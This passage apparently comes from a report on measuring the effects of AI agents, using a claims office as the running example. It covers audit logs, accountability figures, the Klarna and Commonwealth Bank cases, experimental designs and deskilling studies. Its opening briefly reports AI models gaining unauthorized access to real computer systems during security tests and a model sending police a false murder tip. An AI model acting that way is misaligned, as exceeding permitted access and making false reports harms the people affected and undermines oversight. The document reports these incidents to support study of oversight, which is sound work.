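AI agents do not follow a fixed set of rules as MiDAS did, but they can leave much more detailed records. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts after discovering that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. Software selected 9.2 million of the transcripts, which a model then read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found no further cases as serious as the four already known. No employer could review its employees' past work on that scale. An office can also run an old claim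 through the agent again with one fact changed, such as the policyholder's address, to see whether the decision changes, a test that would not work on a handler who remembers the claim.

But somebody has to examine the records. The fourth of Anthropic's incidents happened in January 2026, and the company identified it only in August because an earlier search had missed the relevant transcripts. MiDAS kept its log throughout the 22 months in which it issued false findings. A log of decisions also leaves out much of what matters for accountability, such as why a manager chose a particular rule, who objected to it, or whether a letter reached the person it accused. The insurer would have to record those separately.

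### Measuring accountability

An office can measure accountability with four figures, though each of them can mislead.

| Measure | What the claims office records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Named owners | Who sets the rule, who can halt the agent and who repairs mistakes, for each type of decision | The person named has no real power or has left |
| Time to detect | Days from the first wrong decision to the day someone with the power to act learns of it | The office starts counting at the first complaint |
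| Time to correct | Days from detection until the policyholder has the money and a corrected record | The average leaves out cases that are still open |
| Appeals upheld | Share of appeals that the policyholder wins, sorted by reason | Most people with a wrongful refusal never appeal |

The same person can own a decision in all three senses, which is simpler. Whether or not the law requires a named owner, the office should check that naming one gives people a way to get a decision changed. A colleague could pose as a policyholder, call about a refused claim, and time how long it takes to reach someone who can reverse the refusal. In Michigan, the director's name was on every form, but a person who called the collections unit could not reach anyone able to stop the collection.

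Faster detection can spare many people. The agency eventually reversed about two-thirds of the roughly 2,400 fraud findings that MiDAS produced each month, or about 1,600 for every month of delay. Even a developer that studies its models closely can be slow. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, and the company told them 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

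The average time to correct an error should be reported with a separate count of open cases. If the office finds ten wrongful refusals, corrects eight within five days and leaves two unresolved for over a year, the average is still five days or less because it covers only corrected cases. Such an average would have left out Colvin's case for nearly six years.

Appeals are the most informative of the four figures but cover the fewest people. Suppose the agent refuses 1,000 claims, 20 policyholders appeal and 12 of them win. The 60% success rate is a reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence about the other 980 refusals. If an experienced handler rechecks a random 100 of those and finds 15 wrong, the office can estimate that about 147 people were wrongly refused and never appealed, give or take about 70. The appeals would have revealed only 12 of roughly 159 mistakes. The handler should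 recheck each claim before seeing the agent's decision, to avoid just agreeing with it.

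## Comparing a deployment with what would have happened without it

Human handlers refuse valid claims too, so an insurer that finds 159 wrongful refusals can't tell what the agent has changed unless it knows how many there would have been without the agent. Companies often announce an agent's results without this comparison, as the Commonwealth Bank of Australia and the payments company Klarna did before they changed their approach.

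### Commonwealth Bank and Klarna

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot. The bot sorts incoming calls, according to iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*. Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure* reports that the bank claimed the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. But the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

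In August, the bank reversed the cuts. It confirmed to Information Age that it had been wrong to call the jobs unnecessary, and HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* includes its apology. The Augusta-Margaret River Times, citing the Australian Financial Review, reports that the bank had to admit calls had risen.

The bank's claim about the bot could be true even if calls rose. Suppose staff used to take 50,000 calls a week and now take 53,000. If a change in interest rates would have pushed calls to 55,000 without the bot, then the bot cut calls by 2,000. If calls would have reached only 52,000, the bot added 1,000, perhaps because it sent people to the wrong department and they called again. Either way, the bank needs enough staff for 53,000 calls, so cutting jobs was a mistake.

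In February 2024, Klarna, which offers "buy now, pay later" loans, announced its AI assistant's first-month results in a release reproduced in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time employees and customers were as satisfied with it as with people. It also reported 25% fewer repeat inquiries and said customers finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11. But in May 2025, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). Klarna began hiring customer service workers again, although only two had started at the time, according to Newswav's *Klarna’s AI replaced 700 workers*.

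By November 2025, Klarna claimed that its assistant did the work of 853 people and had saved $60 million. Customer Experience Dive (2025) reports that customer service and operations cost $50 million in the third quarter of 2025, up from $42 million a year earlier. These figures are compatible because Klarna had 32% more active users, so the cost per user fell by about 10%.

The evidence was less clear by the second quarter of 2026, when Klarna (2026) spent $58 million on customer service and operations, up from $51 million. Klarna's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) gives growth of 8% in active users and 18% in the value of purchases. The cost therefore rose about 5% per user but fell about 4% per dollar of purchases. In November 2026, Klarna reported that growth had slowed to 7% in users and 10% in purchases. Slower growth probably means fewer questions from new customers, so the next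 change in cost may also have little to do with the assistant.

The $60 million is presumably an estimate of what the same work would have cost with human workers. But some customers may ask a chatbot things they would never have waited 11 minutes to ask a person, in which case Klarna would have had fewer chats to pay for without the assistant. The satisfaction scores are also hard to interpret. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that AI agents are good at simple questions and that people get the more nuanced ones. If so, equal scores don't mean that the assistant and human agents would do equally well on the same questions.

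Klarna also reported in February 2026 that its revenue had grown 104% since late 2022 while its headcount fell 49%, and it credited AI. This before-and-after comparison covers three years in which much else about the company changed. The headcount probably also leaves out the few thousand customer service workers Klarna employed through outsourcing firms in 2025.

Neither the two companies' figures nor the reversals can show whether the agents made service better or worse. Siemiatkowski's remark about lower quality is fairly persuasive, since chief executives seldom gain by admitting to it, but he did not say how much lower the quality was, or what he was comparing it with. Leggett also said that Klarna had laid off people with institutional knowledge, a loss that its published metrics don't measure.

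### Defining the effect

An agent's effect on an office is the difference between two possible histories of that office:

effect = outcome with the agent − outcome without the agent

Nobody can observe the same office on the same date both with and without the agent. Suppose an insurer's claims office had twelve capable handlers when it started using an agent and, three years later, has six. The agent's effect is a loss of three handlers if retirements would have reduced the number to nine anyway, but a loss of nine if the office would have grown to fifteen. The insurer has to use other offices or other periods to estimate how many handlers the office would have had without the agent.

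Difference-in-differences estimates what would have happened without the agent by assuming that the offices with it would otherwise have changed as much as the offices without it. In an invented example, an insurer counts the calls its staff have to answer each day.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices with the agent | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Offices without the agent | 100 | 80 | −20 |

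A manager who looks only at the offices with the agent will report a gain, because staff there answer 10 fewer calls. The comparison gives the opposite result:

estimated effect = (90 − 100) − (80 − 100) = +10 calls

Perhaps the insurer rewrote a confusing renewal letter in the same month, which prevented 20 calls a day everywhere, and the agent's unclear answers caused 10 new calls a day.

This conclusion depends on the assumption of parallel trends. If the offices with the agent have few renewals, the new letter might have prevented only 5 calls a day there. They would then have had 95 calls without the agent, so the agent prevented 5. The insurer can look for such a problem by checking whether calls rose and fell together in both groups during the previous two years, but this check can't rule out a new difference that starts in the same month as the agent.

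The check itself can also go wrong. Agyekum (2026), in *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*, created artificial records for 20,000 companies with a known AI effect and ran the planned analysis on them. The analysis recovered the effect, but a common test of earlier trends raised far too many false alarms when it grouped the companies into only about 40 industries. These results describe the method, not any real effect of AI. Before a rollout, an insurer could run a similar test by adding an imaginary 10% rise in calls to last year's records for a few offices and seeing whether its analysts find it.

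### Designs that control who gets the agent

Random assignment is the best protection against differing trends. An insurer with 20 offices could measure all of them, give the agent to 10 chosen at random, and later compare those 10 with the rest. Differences in managers, customers and weather then balance out on average, as do differences that nobody recorded.

With only 20 offices, however, they may not balance out in the insurer's single draw. If the change in daily calls typically varies by 10 between offices for unrelated reasons, the estimate has a margin of error of about 9 calls, which the loss of 10 in the example would barely exceed. Halving the margin would take about 80 offices. The insurer can also narrow it by pairing similar offices and drawing lots within each pair.

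Some offices will ignore the agent that the draw gave them. The insurer should still count them with their assigned group, as the analysts of Gap's scheduling experiment did with its stores. The result is the effect of offering the agent, which depends on how many people take up the offer:

effect of offering = share who use it × average effect on users

If offering the agent raises the number of closed claims by 4% and half the staff use it, users close 8% more claims. This holds only if the offer doesn't affect people who never use the agent. In an office it often does, for instance when non-users have to answer calls about the agent's mistakes.

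Even in a well-run experiment, an average can hide opposite effects. *Who Uses AI (and How)?* (Imas, 2026) describes a study of 640 small-business owners in Kenya, in which Otis and colleagues gave a randomly chosen group access to an AI adviser. The average effect was zero, but revenue rose by more than 15% among owners who had been doing well, while weaker performers did about 8% worse. The adviser gave both groups similar advice, but the weaker performers asked about harder, more open-ended problems, where its advice was less usable. A company that saw only the average might cancel a tool that was helping half its branches.

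Managers who would refuse to deny half their offices an agent may agree to a **stepped rollout**, in which offices start at different times. The insurer could randomly assign offices to four waves of five, starting six months apart, and compare each wave with the offices still waiting. The waiting offices must carry on as if no agent were coming. If their managers stop hiring trainees because an agent will arrive next year, those offices will lose some of the skill the insurer wants to measure even before they get the agent.

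Comparing new users with earlier ones can also make the analysis badly wrong. Without the agent, neither office in the table below would have lost any capable handlers.

| Capable handlers | Start | After year 1 | After year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office A, agent from the start | 12 | 11 | 8 |
| Office B, agent from the second year | 12 | 12 | 11 |

In the second year, Office B lost one handler and Office A lost three. An analyst who used Office A as the comparison would conclude that the agent had kept Office B from losing two more handlers. Older regression methods can mix in such comparisons without the analyst noticing. Newer methods compare only with offices that have not started, but those offices eventually run out, as they did in the study of the software company that doubled its pull requests. With four waves six months apart, the last office starts after 18 months, so the insurer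 can't use the design to measure effects that take longer.

**Permanent holdout group.** To measure an effect over three years, the insurer has to keep some randomly chosen offices without the agent for all three. If the agent saves $200,000 per office a year, holding out two offices costs $1.2 million in lost savings. The insurer can weigh this cost against how much the result would help with decisions such as how many trainees to hire in the other 18 offices.

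Two offices are too few for a precise estimate, since one expert's retirement could change the result. The holdout group may also become less representative over time, for example if ambitious handlers transfer to offices with newer tools or head office stops maintaining the old software. The insurer should decide beforehand what evidence would end the holdout, because withholding an agent that clearly prevents wrongful refusals would harm customers.

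Holding back a random tenth of the claims in every office from the agent would be cheaper and would show how well the agent decides claims. But it couldn't show how the agent affects handlers' skill, because the same handlers would work both alongside the agent and on the held-back claims.

**Switching on and off.** An insurer with a single office can toss a coin each Monday to decide whether to use the agent that week, then compare the weeks with and without it. The office's staff, customers and management are nearly the same in both conditions. The method works well for effects that appear and vanish quickly, such as shorter phone waits.

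An experiment that switches the agent on and off from week to week fails when one week's condition affects the next week's outcome, which is called carryover. Suppose 110 claims arrive each day, and the office can close 130 with the agent but only 80 without it. Weeks without the agent leave a backlog, so the office closes 130 claims a day when the agent returns. The experiment therefore shows a gain of 50 claims a day. But an office that always used the agent would close only the 110 claims that arrived each day, so the lasting gain is 30. Ignoring the first day or two after each switch doesn't help if the backlog takes longer to clear.

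Agents also leave things behind when someone switches them off, such as searchable notes, half-finished cases and instructions to customers. Their effects on skill last even longer. If handlers lose practice during the weeks with the agent, they are still out of practice in the weeks without it. Subtracting one set of weeks from the other cancels the loss, so the estimated effect on skill could be zero while everyone's skill declines.

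### Designs that work with records

Most companies ask about effects only after the agent is running. They can still use a **matched comparison**, which pairs each office that has the agent with a similar one that does not. The analyst might match them on size, types of claims and several years of past results. The method assumes that the two offices in each pair don't differ in some unrecorded way that affects the outcome. A well-run office may both volunteer for the agent and train its staff better, so the analyst could credit the agent with the results of good management.

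Matching on too short a record causes a different error. Suppose an office that normally has 100 open claims has 140 after a bad month, and head office sends it the agent because of the backlog. The backlog would probably have returned to 100 without help. If the analyst matches this office with one that always has 140 open claims, the agent will appear to have cleared 40. Matching on two years of data would have avoided this, because the two offices had different normal backlogs.

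When there is no similar office to compare with, an analyst can use an **interrupted time series**, which compares an office with its own past. The analyst fits a trend to the months before the agent was deployed, extends it, and measures how far the actual results depart from it. Suppose daily calls had been falling by 2 a month for two years and stood at 100 when the agent started. If there are 90 daily calls six months later, that is 2 more than the 88 the trend predicts, even though a before-and-after comparison would show a reduction of 10.

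Commonwealth Bank could have done this with its own weekly call counts before announcing any cuts. The method works only if the old trend would have continued and nothing else changed when the agent arrived. Seasonal patterns can mislead when there are only a few months of earlier data, and a merger or price rise in the month the agent arrives can ruin the comparison. A second series that the agent should not affect, such as calls about lost cards, provides a partial check. The method is also weak for slow effects, because few trends are steady enough to project three years ahead with confidence.

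### What makes agents hard to compare

These designs predate AI agents, which make several of the designs' assumptions less plausible. The first problem is spillover, in which an agent in one place changes results somewhere else. Suppose two offices each answer 100 calls a day, and an agent in the first passes 10 difficult ones to a shared line that the second office answers. The first office now takes 90 calls and the second 110. Difference-in-differences gives a reduction of 20 calls a day, although the insurer's staff still answer 200 in total.

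Spillovers can also make a good agent look useless. If all offices can search the agent's explanations, handlers without the agent will learn from them too, and the difference between the groups will shrink. An insurer can limit both errors by assigning the agent to whole regions whose offices share phone lines and records. It should also add up the results for the whole company. Spillovers can also occur between companies. Agyekum points out that an adopter may gain partly by taking business from rivals, in which case an estimate that is correct for the adopter would exaggerate the gain to the industry.

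Voluntary adoption adds to the difficulty because many people with access to an agent don't use it. Imas reports a study by Chen and Stratton of 100,000 engineers at 500 companies that bought AI coding tools at different times. Only about half the engineers had started using the tools 18 months after their company bought them. People who choose to use AI tools often had advantages already. Humlum and Vestergaard studied 18,000 Danish workers and found that those who adopted ChatGPT had earned more than the others before it existed.

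Employees also choose which tasks to delegate. If handlers give the agent easy claims and keep the hard ones, their average time per claim rises while the agent's stays low. Comparing the two averages would then make the agent appear to save time even if it saved none. The insurer can avoid this by measuring how long the office takes to settle all its claims, whoever handles them.

Results also depend on the help that people get. Imas describes Microsoft's introduction of its Copilot assistant in one division, where use surged, then collapsed because employees had no protected time to learn it. Use recovered after managers changed their approach. A trial would have produced different results in the first month, after the collapse and after the recovery, so evaluators should record training and actual use along with outcomes.

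This may be one reason why gains shrink outside the laboratory. *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), found that generative AI raised productivity by 20% to 60% in controlled trials and 15% to 30% in field experiments. Gains were generally lower still in natural experiments, where researchers study changes they did not arrange. More than 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks. The studies tested older tools, and today's agents may produce larger gains in all three settings, but a buyer still shouldn't expect to match the gains from a controlled trial.

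Staff turnover can completely hide an office's loss of skill. Suppose four of an office's twelve handlers can settle disputed flood claims, and three of those four quit because supervising the agent bores them. An analyst who tests only the handlers who stay will find that nobody has lost any skill, even though the office has gone from four people who can settle these claims to one. The departures are part of the agent's effect, so the insurer has to measure what each office can do at each date, not just track the people who remain.

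The effect of a change of manager can also be mistaken for an effect of the agent. Imas also summarizes data from a car manufacturer, a restaurant chain and a retailer, where participation in training rose within weeks when a manager who encouraged it replaced one who did not. If an insurer puts new managers in charge of the offices that receive the agent, it can't separate their effect from the agent's.

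Finally, offices in the comparison group may start using AI themselves. Agyekum cites official figures for Canada, where 6.1% of businesses were using AI in their production or services in mid-2024 and 19.2% were doing so two years later. Employees can also use AI without telling their employer. Suppose an agent truly prevents 10 calls a day wherever staff use it. If 90% of the offices assigned to it use it, but 40% of the comparison offices have found something equivalent, the measured difference is only half the true effect:

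10 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 5 calls

Evaluators can ask employees in the comparison offices which AI tools they use and correct for that use, though employees may not answer honestly if the tools are forbidden. Evaluators can also use the measured difference to judge whether the official agent is better than the tools employees would choose themselves, which may matter more to a company that can't stop its employees from using AI.

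Agyekum proposes a third approach for when AI affects every company. It ranks companies by how much of their payroll, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, went to occupations whose work generative AI can do. It then compares productivity changes at more and less exposed companies. A company couldn't have chosen its earlier workforce in response to a tool that did not yet exist, which removes one source of bias. But since every company has some exposure, the method can estimate only the difference between high and low exposure, not the total effect of AI.

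### Why the unit should be the team, site or company

A researcher has to decide what to assign to the agent and what to compare. The unit could be a customer, an employee, an office or a whole company, and the right choice depends on the outcome being measured.

Commonwealth Bank could have tested its claim about call volumes by randomly assigning half its customers to the voice bot and the other half to the old system. Over two months, it could have counted the calls from each half that its staff had to answer, including repeat calls. With thousands of customers in each half, the estimate of the bot's effect on those calls would have been precise. But the same employees would have served both halves, so the test could not have shown whether the bot had changed what they knew or how well they would cope without it.

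Those outcomes depend on the office as a group. Whether an office can handle a storm's claims while the agent is down depends on who is on duty, what the records contain and how people divide the work. If the insurer gave the agent to only six of the twelve handlers in an office, the other six might still know how to settle claims by hand and could cover for their colleagues. The office would then pass a test that it would fail if everyone had used the agent. To measure the agent's effect on the office, the insurer has to give it to every handler there and compare that office with whole offices that don't have the agent.

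Treating handlers as independent also makes results look more certain than they are, because people in one office share a manager, local customers and habits. Statisticians correct for this with

effective sample = number of people / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of people per office, and ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between offices. Twenty offices with twelve handlers each give a total of 240 handlers. If ρ is 0.2, they provide only as much information as 75 independent people. For an outcome with only one value per office, such as recovery time, the sample size is 20.

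Chen and Stratton's results show how much it can matter whether an evaluation measures individual engineers or whole companies. Engineers at companies that adopted AI tools did 8.5% more coding and finished tasks 8.7% faster, with no measurable loss of quality, but this did not lead to more company output overall. Companies that sell software did produce significantly more, but those that use it internally, such as a retailer maintaining its website, did not. An evaluation of individual engineers would have shown about the same success at both kinds of company.

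Larger units are harder to find for comparison. An insurer with only one office has no others to compare it with, so a long record of its own past may be the best evidence it has. Several insurers could pool their results if they agreed to measure the same things and deploy their agents on randomly chosen dates. They would still have to wait years to measure the slowest effects, unless they found reliable surrogates, which are early measurements that predict later outcomes.

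## Testing people and processes with the agent switched off

To learn what its handlers can still do by themselves, the insurer needs to switch the agent off after a period of use and measure the people or the process without it. Even the best comparison group shows only how well offices do while the agent is running.

### Four situations in one office

An office's performance depends on whether the agent is on that day and on how long people have worked with it. In an invented example, the insurer gives its handlers old disputed claims whose correct outcomes it knows, and records the share they decide correctly in each of the four possible situations.

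| | No past use of the agent | Two years of use |
|---|---|---|
| Agent off today | 80% | 70% |
| Agent on today | 90% | 88% |

Each pair of scores answers a different question.

| Comparison | Calculation | Result (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate gain: what the agent adds for people who have never used it | 90 − 80 | +10 |
| Skill change: what two years of use did to unaided work | 70 − 80 | −10 |
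| Net effect: the office today compared with an office that never had the agent | 88 − 80 | +8 |
| Present gap: what the office would lose today by switching the agent off | 88 − 70 | +18 |

The present gap is the easiest to measure once everyone uses the agent. The insurer can switch it off for a random half of the test claims and compare the two halves. But the result, 18 points, is more than twice the net effect, because the handlers in the comparison have lost skill to the agent themselves:

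net effect = present gap + skill change

According to Aouad and colleagues, *Skill atrophy and AI productivity measurement* (Bondi and Johnson, 2026) argues that standard estimates from trials and from panels (which follow the same workers over time) overstate AI's net effect. The table shows how this can happen in a panel. If handlers work without the agent every Friday, the difference between Fridays and other days grows from 10 points to 18 over the two years. A manager could easily conclude that the agent had improved, although scores fell slightly with the agent and a lot without it.

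A randomized trial avoids the error if its comparison group has never used the agent. The error can also understate the agent's benefit. If handlers learn from the agent and after two years score 86% without it and 92% with it, the present gap is only 6 points, but the net effect is 12. The insurer might then cancel an agent that had taught its staff a good deal.

Without comparison offices, the insurer has to get the 80% figure from the handlers' scores before the agent was deployed, and assume that nothing else has changed their skill since. The best-known study of deskilling by AI makes that assumption.

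### Colonoscopy in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors' skill is commonly measured by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the live video. Its role is much narrower than an AI agent's, since the doctor still carries out the whole examination.

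Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced such software in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used AI. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after, 1,443 in all (Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Together with the detection rate with AI, about 25.3%, these two sets of examinations fill three of the four cells.

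| | Before AI arrived | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| AI off | 28.4% (226 of 795) | 22.4% (145 of 648) |
| AI on | No data | About 25.3% |

In the later months, detection with AI was 2.9 points higher than unaided detection, but 3.1 points lower than unaided detection in the earlier months. A hospital that looked only at the later months would see the gain and miss the decline. Only the 6-point fall in unaided detection is statistically clear, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The other two differences each have a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so either could be zero.

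If the fall is real, it also casts doubt on earlier estimates of AI's benefit. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomized trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that part of such a difference may come from doctors getting worse at unaided work after using AI. That would be the error Bondi and Johnson describe. Zhou replies that researchers would first have to check, for each trial, whether the doctors who worked without AI had used it before.

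The design does not rule out other explanations. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. He also doubts that doctors who averaged almost 30 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Zhou adds that the study does not report how long doctors spent looking while they withdrew the camera, which strongly affects how much they find.

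The patients in the two periods also differed, but the difference in sex makes the result stronger. Women made up 62% of the earlier group and 55% of the later one. Doctors find adenomas more often in men, so this change alone should have raised detection slightly. The odds of finding an adenoma fell by 27% in the raw figures and by 31% after adjustment for differences such as age and sex.

Harm to patients is less certain than the fall in detection. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination in both periods, though these are too rare for a precise comparison. Sánchez's review of AI in diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), classes the finding as a "signal", meaning a result from a single study or a weak design that other researchers need to test.

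### A Norwegian trial finds no lasting change

A later trial with a different design did test it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimeters or more.

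| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. The less experienced doctors benefited from AI while they had it, but their apparent gain afterward almost disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor had performed each examination.

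This is reassuring, but it does not refute the Polish result. Among the experienced doctors, the trial is compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise, which overlaps with the Polish study's range of an 11% to 47% fall. AI also had no measurable benefit for the experienced Norwegians, who may have paid it little attention and so had no reason to lose skill. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their examinations in the last phase came on average 17 months after those in the first, so ordinary progress could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also performed no more than 25 examinations in the last phase.

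Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had given it up. Any deskilling may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI altogether. The Norwegians' detection rate could even have dropped briefly without much effect on their average. The experienced doctors averaged 174 examinations each in the last phase, so if their detection rate fell by 6 points for the first 20 and then recovered, the phase average would fall by only 0.7 points.

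For the claims office, the Polish design is closer to a sudden outage, when handlers who expected the agent's help have to work without it, while the Norwegian design is closer to giving up the agent permanently. An office that could recover within a month of practice might still do badly on the first morning.

Pedersen and colleagues also cite Okumura and colleagues, who found that unaided detection did not decline over three years of AI use, although ordinary learning could again have hidden a loss. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports that 77% of physicians in an American survey worry about losing skills by relying on AI. The colonoscopy studies give some support to this worry, but they do not yet provide a reliable estimate of how much skill physicians could lose.

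### Outages in customer support

Some tests without AI happen by accident, when the software fails. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond used such outages as tests in their study of an AI assistant for 5,172 customer support workers. The assistant suggested replies during text chats, and the worker decided what to send. Workers resolved 15% more issues per hour on average with the assistant.

During outages, the assistant's suggestions stopped but customers kept writing. Workers who had used the assistant for some time kept part of their gain and still did better than before they got it. They seem to have learned from the suggestions. Workers who followed the suggestions more closely also gained more while the assistant was running. This fits that explanation, although keener workers may both follow advice more closely and learn faster.

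An outage is a good test because nobody chooses which workers it affects, and they have no time to prepare. But it may be brief, and if the same fault slows down other software, the assistant's absence will look more harmful than it is. Workers also improve with time on the job, so the analyst has to compare them with people of similar experience who have used the assistant less.

The result may not carry over to agents that handle the whole conversation. Hundreds of times, these support workers saw a suggested answer, judged it and watched the customer respond. If an agent handles the chat alone, employees don't get that practice unless the company arranges it, for example by having trainees predict the agent's reply before reading it.

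A company that already uses an agent can repeat the analysis with little effort. It needs the times of past outages, the work each person completed during them, and the date each person started using the agent. Most companies probably have all three in their records, though rarely in one place.

### Trials of learning with AI

Randomized trials give firmer evidence of cause, but over much shorter periods. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library (a collection of ready-made code) with or without an AI assistant. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later test of understanding and debugging. They were not significantly faster on average, although those who left all the coding to the AI saved some time.

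*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar harm in trials of other tasks with 1,222 participants. After working with AI, people did worse without it and gave up sooner. Giving up sooner matters in a claims office, where a difficult claim may require a fourth phone call or a second look at the photographs.

Two other trials found no such harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a business problem and write a reply to their boss. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant. Immediately afterward, everyone answered questions about the same problem without AI.

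The assistant raised the scores of people with less education by 1.24 standard deviations and those of people with more education by 0.83. Without it, neither group did worse than people who had never had it. The less educated group scored 0.17 standard deviations higher, about a seventh of their original gain, though the two tests required different things. The second test came right after the task and covered the same business problem, so it mainly shows whether people understood what they had just handed in. It is much weaker evidence of whether they could solve a new problem a month later.

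In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others on an unaided test that day. They were still 5.1 points ahead when tested again a week later, so about 76% of the gain had lasted.

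Differences in how people used the AI may explain much of the disagreement between these trials. Contractor and Reyes found that students with AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching. Students who mainly asked it to explain things kept their gains in test scores, while those who had it write for them lost their entire gain in essay quality when they had to write alone. Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of working with the assistant, three of which kept people thinking and preserved their learning. Cruces and colleagues found that people who relied heavily on the AI did well on the task whether or not they made an effort, but did much better on the unaided questions only if they had made an effort.

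None of these trials randomly assigned people to a way of using AI, so more diligent people may have chosen better habits and learned more regardless of those habits. An insurer could test this by requiring a random half of its trainees to write down their own decision before they see the agent's.

Scores achieved with AI are a poor substitute for testing people without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) had participants solve logic puzzles alone, then with optional AI help, and finally alone again. For those who used AI, scores with its help consistently overstated how well they did alone afterward. People who never asked for help improved substantially from the first phase to the last, though they may have been better at puzzles to begin with.

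These trials mostly involve people learning a skill, while the colonoscopy studies also cover experts who might lose one. The trials lasted minutes or hours, and both Cruces and colleagues and Contractor and Reyes used assistants older than today's agents. A more capable agent may explain things better, but it also gives people less reason to try a task themselves.

### Google's post-period method

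Researchers at Google faced a similar problem with advertising. Showing more ads on a search page earns more money in a short experiment, but users who see many poor ads learn to ignore ads in general. In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold and colleagues (2015) separated the effect of what users had learned from the effect of what they were seeing that day.

The experiment has three periods. In the first, two random groups of users see the same ads, which confirms that the groups behave alike. In the second, one group sees more ads for weeks or months. In the third, called the post-period, both groups see the same ads again. If 3.0% of one group's searches now lead to a click on an ad and 2.7% of the other's do, the difference must come from the earlier exposure, because both groups are seeing the same ads.

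They could also measure learning without ending the treatment. Some users saw the extra ads every day, while others saw them on one randomly chosen day. On that day, both groups saw the same page, but only the first group had long exposure to the extra ads. Google used findings from this research to halve the number of ads on its mobile search pages.

The post-period method compares the two scores in the "agent off" row of the two-by-two table. Suppose the insurer gives an agent to ten randomly chosen offices for two years and withholds it from ten others. All twenty then work without it for the same week. If the offices that had the agent close 55 claims a day and the others close 80, two years of use have reduced unaided capacity by 25 claims a day. A storm that week affects both groups, as does any change in the software or the claims themselves. The Polish study could not rule out such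 changes, because it had no centers that went without AI throughout.

The method that keeps the treatment running, which compares the scores in the "agent on" row, suits offices less well. People need no training to view an ad, but handlers new to the agent don't know how to use it. They may do worse than long-term users for that reason alone, which would hide any loss of skill among the long-term users.

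Testing employees raises two further problems. Handlers know that the agent is off, so they may prepare or try unusually hard. Their skill also starts to recover during the test, so the insurer should report results for each day. The first day's results show what would happen in an outage, and the speed of recovery suggests whether people have lost knowledge or are only out of practice.

### Running the test safely

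A test without the agent can hurt customers if handlers have lost the skill. The insurer can limit this risk by starting with closed claims and moving to live work only when the results are good enough.

| Test | How the claims office runs it | What it measures | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed claims | Handlers decide old claims with known outcomes, without seeing the original decision | Individual judgment | Handlers remember the claim |
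| Live claims with a second check | A handler decides first, and an expert compares the decision with the agent's before the letter goes out | Judgment on current cases | Slower service |
| Planned outage | The whole office works without the agent for a morning, then for a day | Staffing, records, handovers and speed | Delays to urgent claims |

For a planned outage, the office should choose a quiet day, exempt urgent claims and name a person who can switch the agent back on. It should decide in advance what would end the test, such as a backlog of more than 50 claims. The office might give staff a week's notice of the first test and no notice of a later one, since real outages seldom come with a warning. Airlines can practice rarer emergencies in simulators, and an office can build a modest equivalent from a copy of its claims system.

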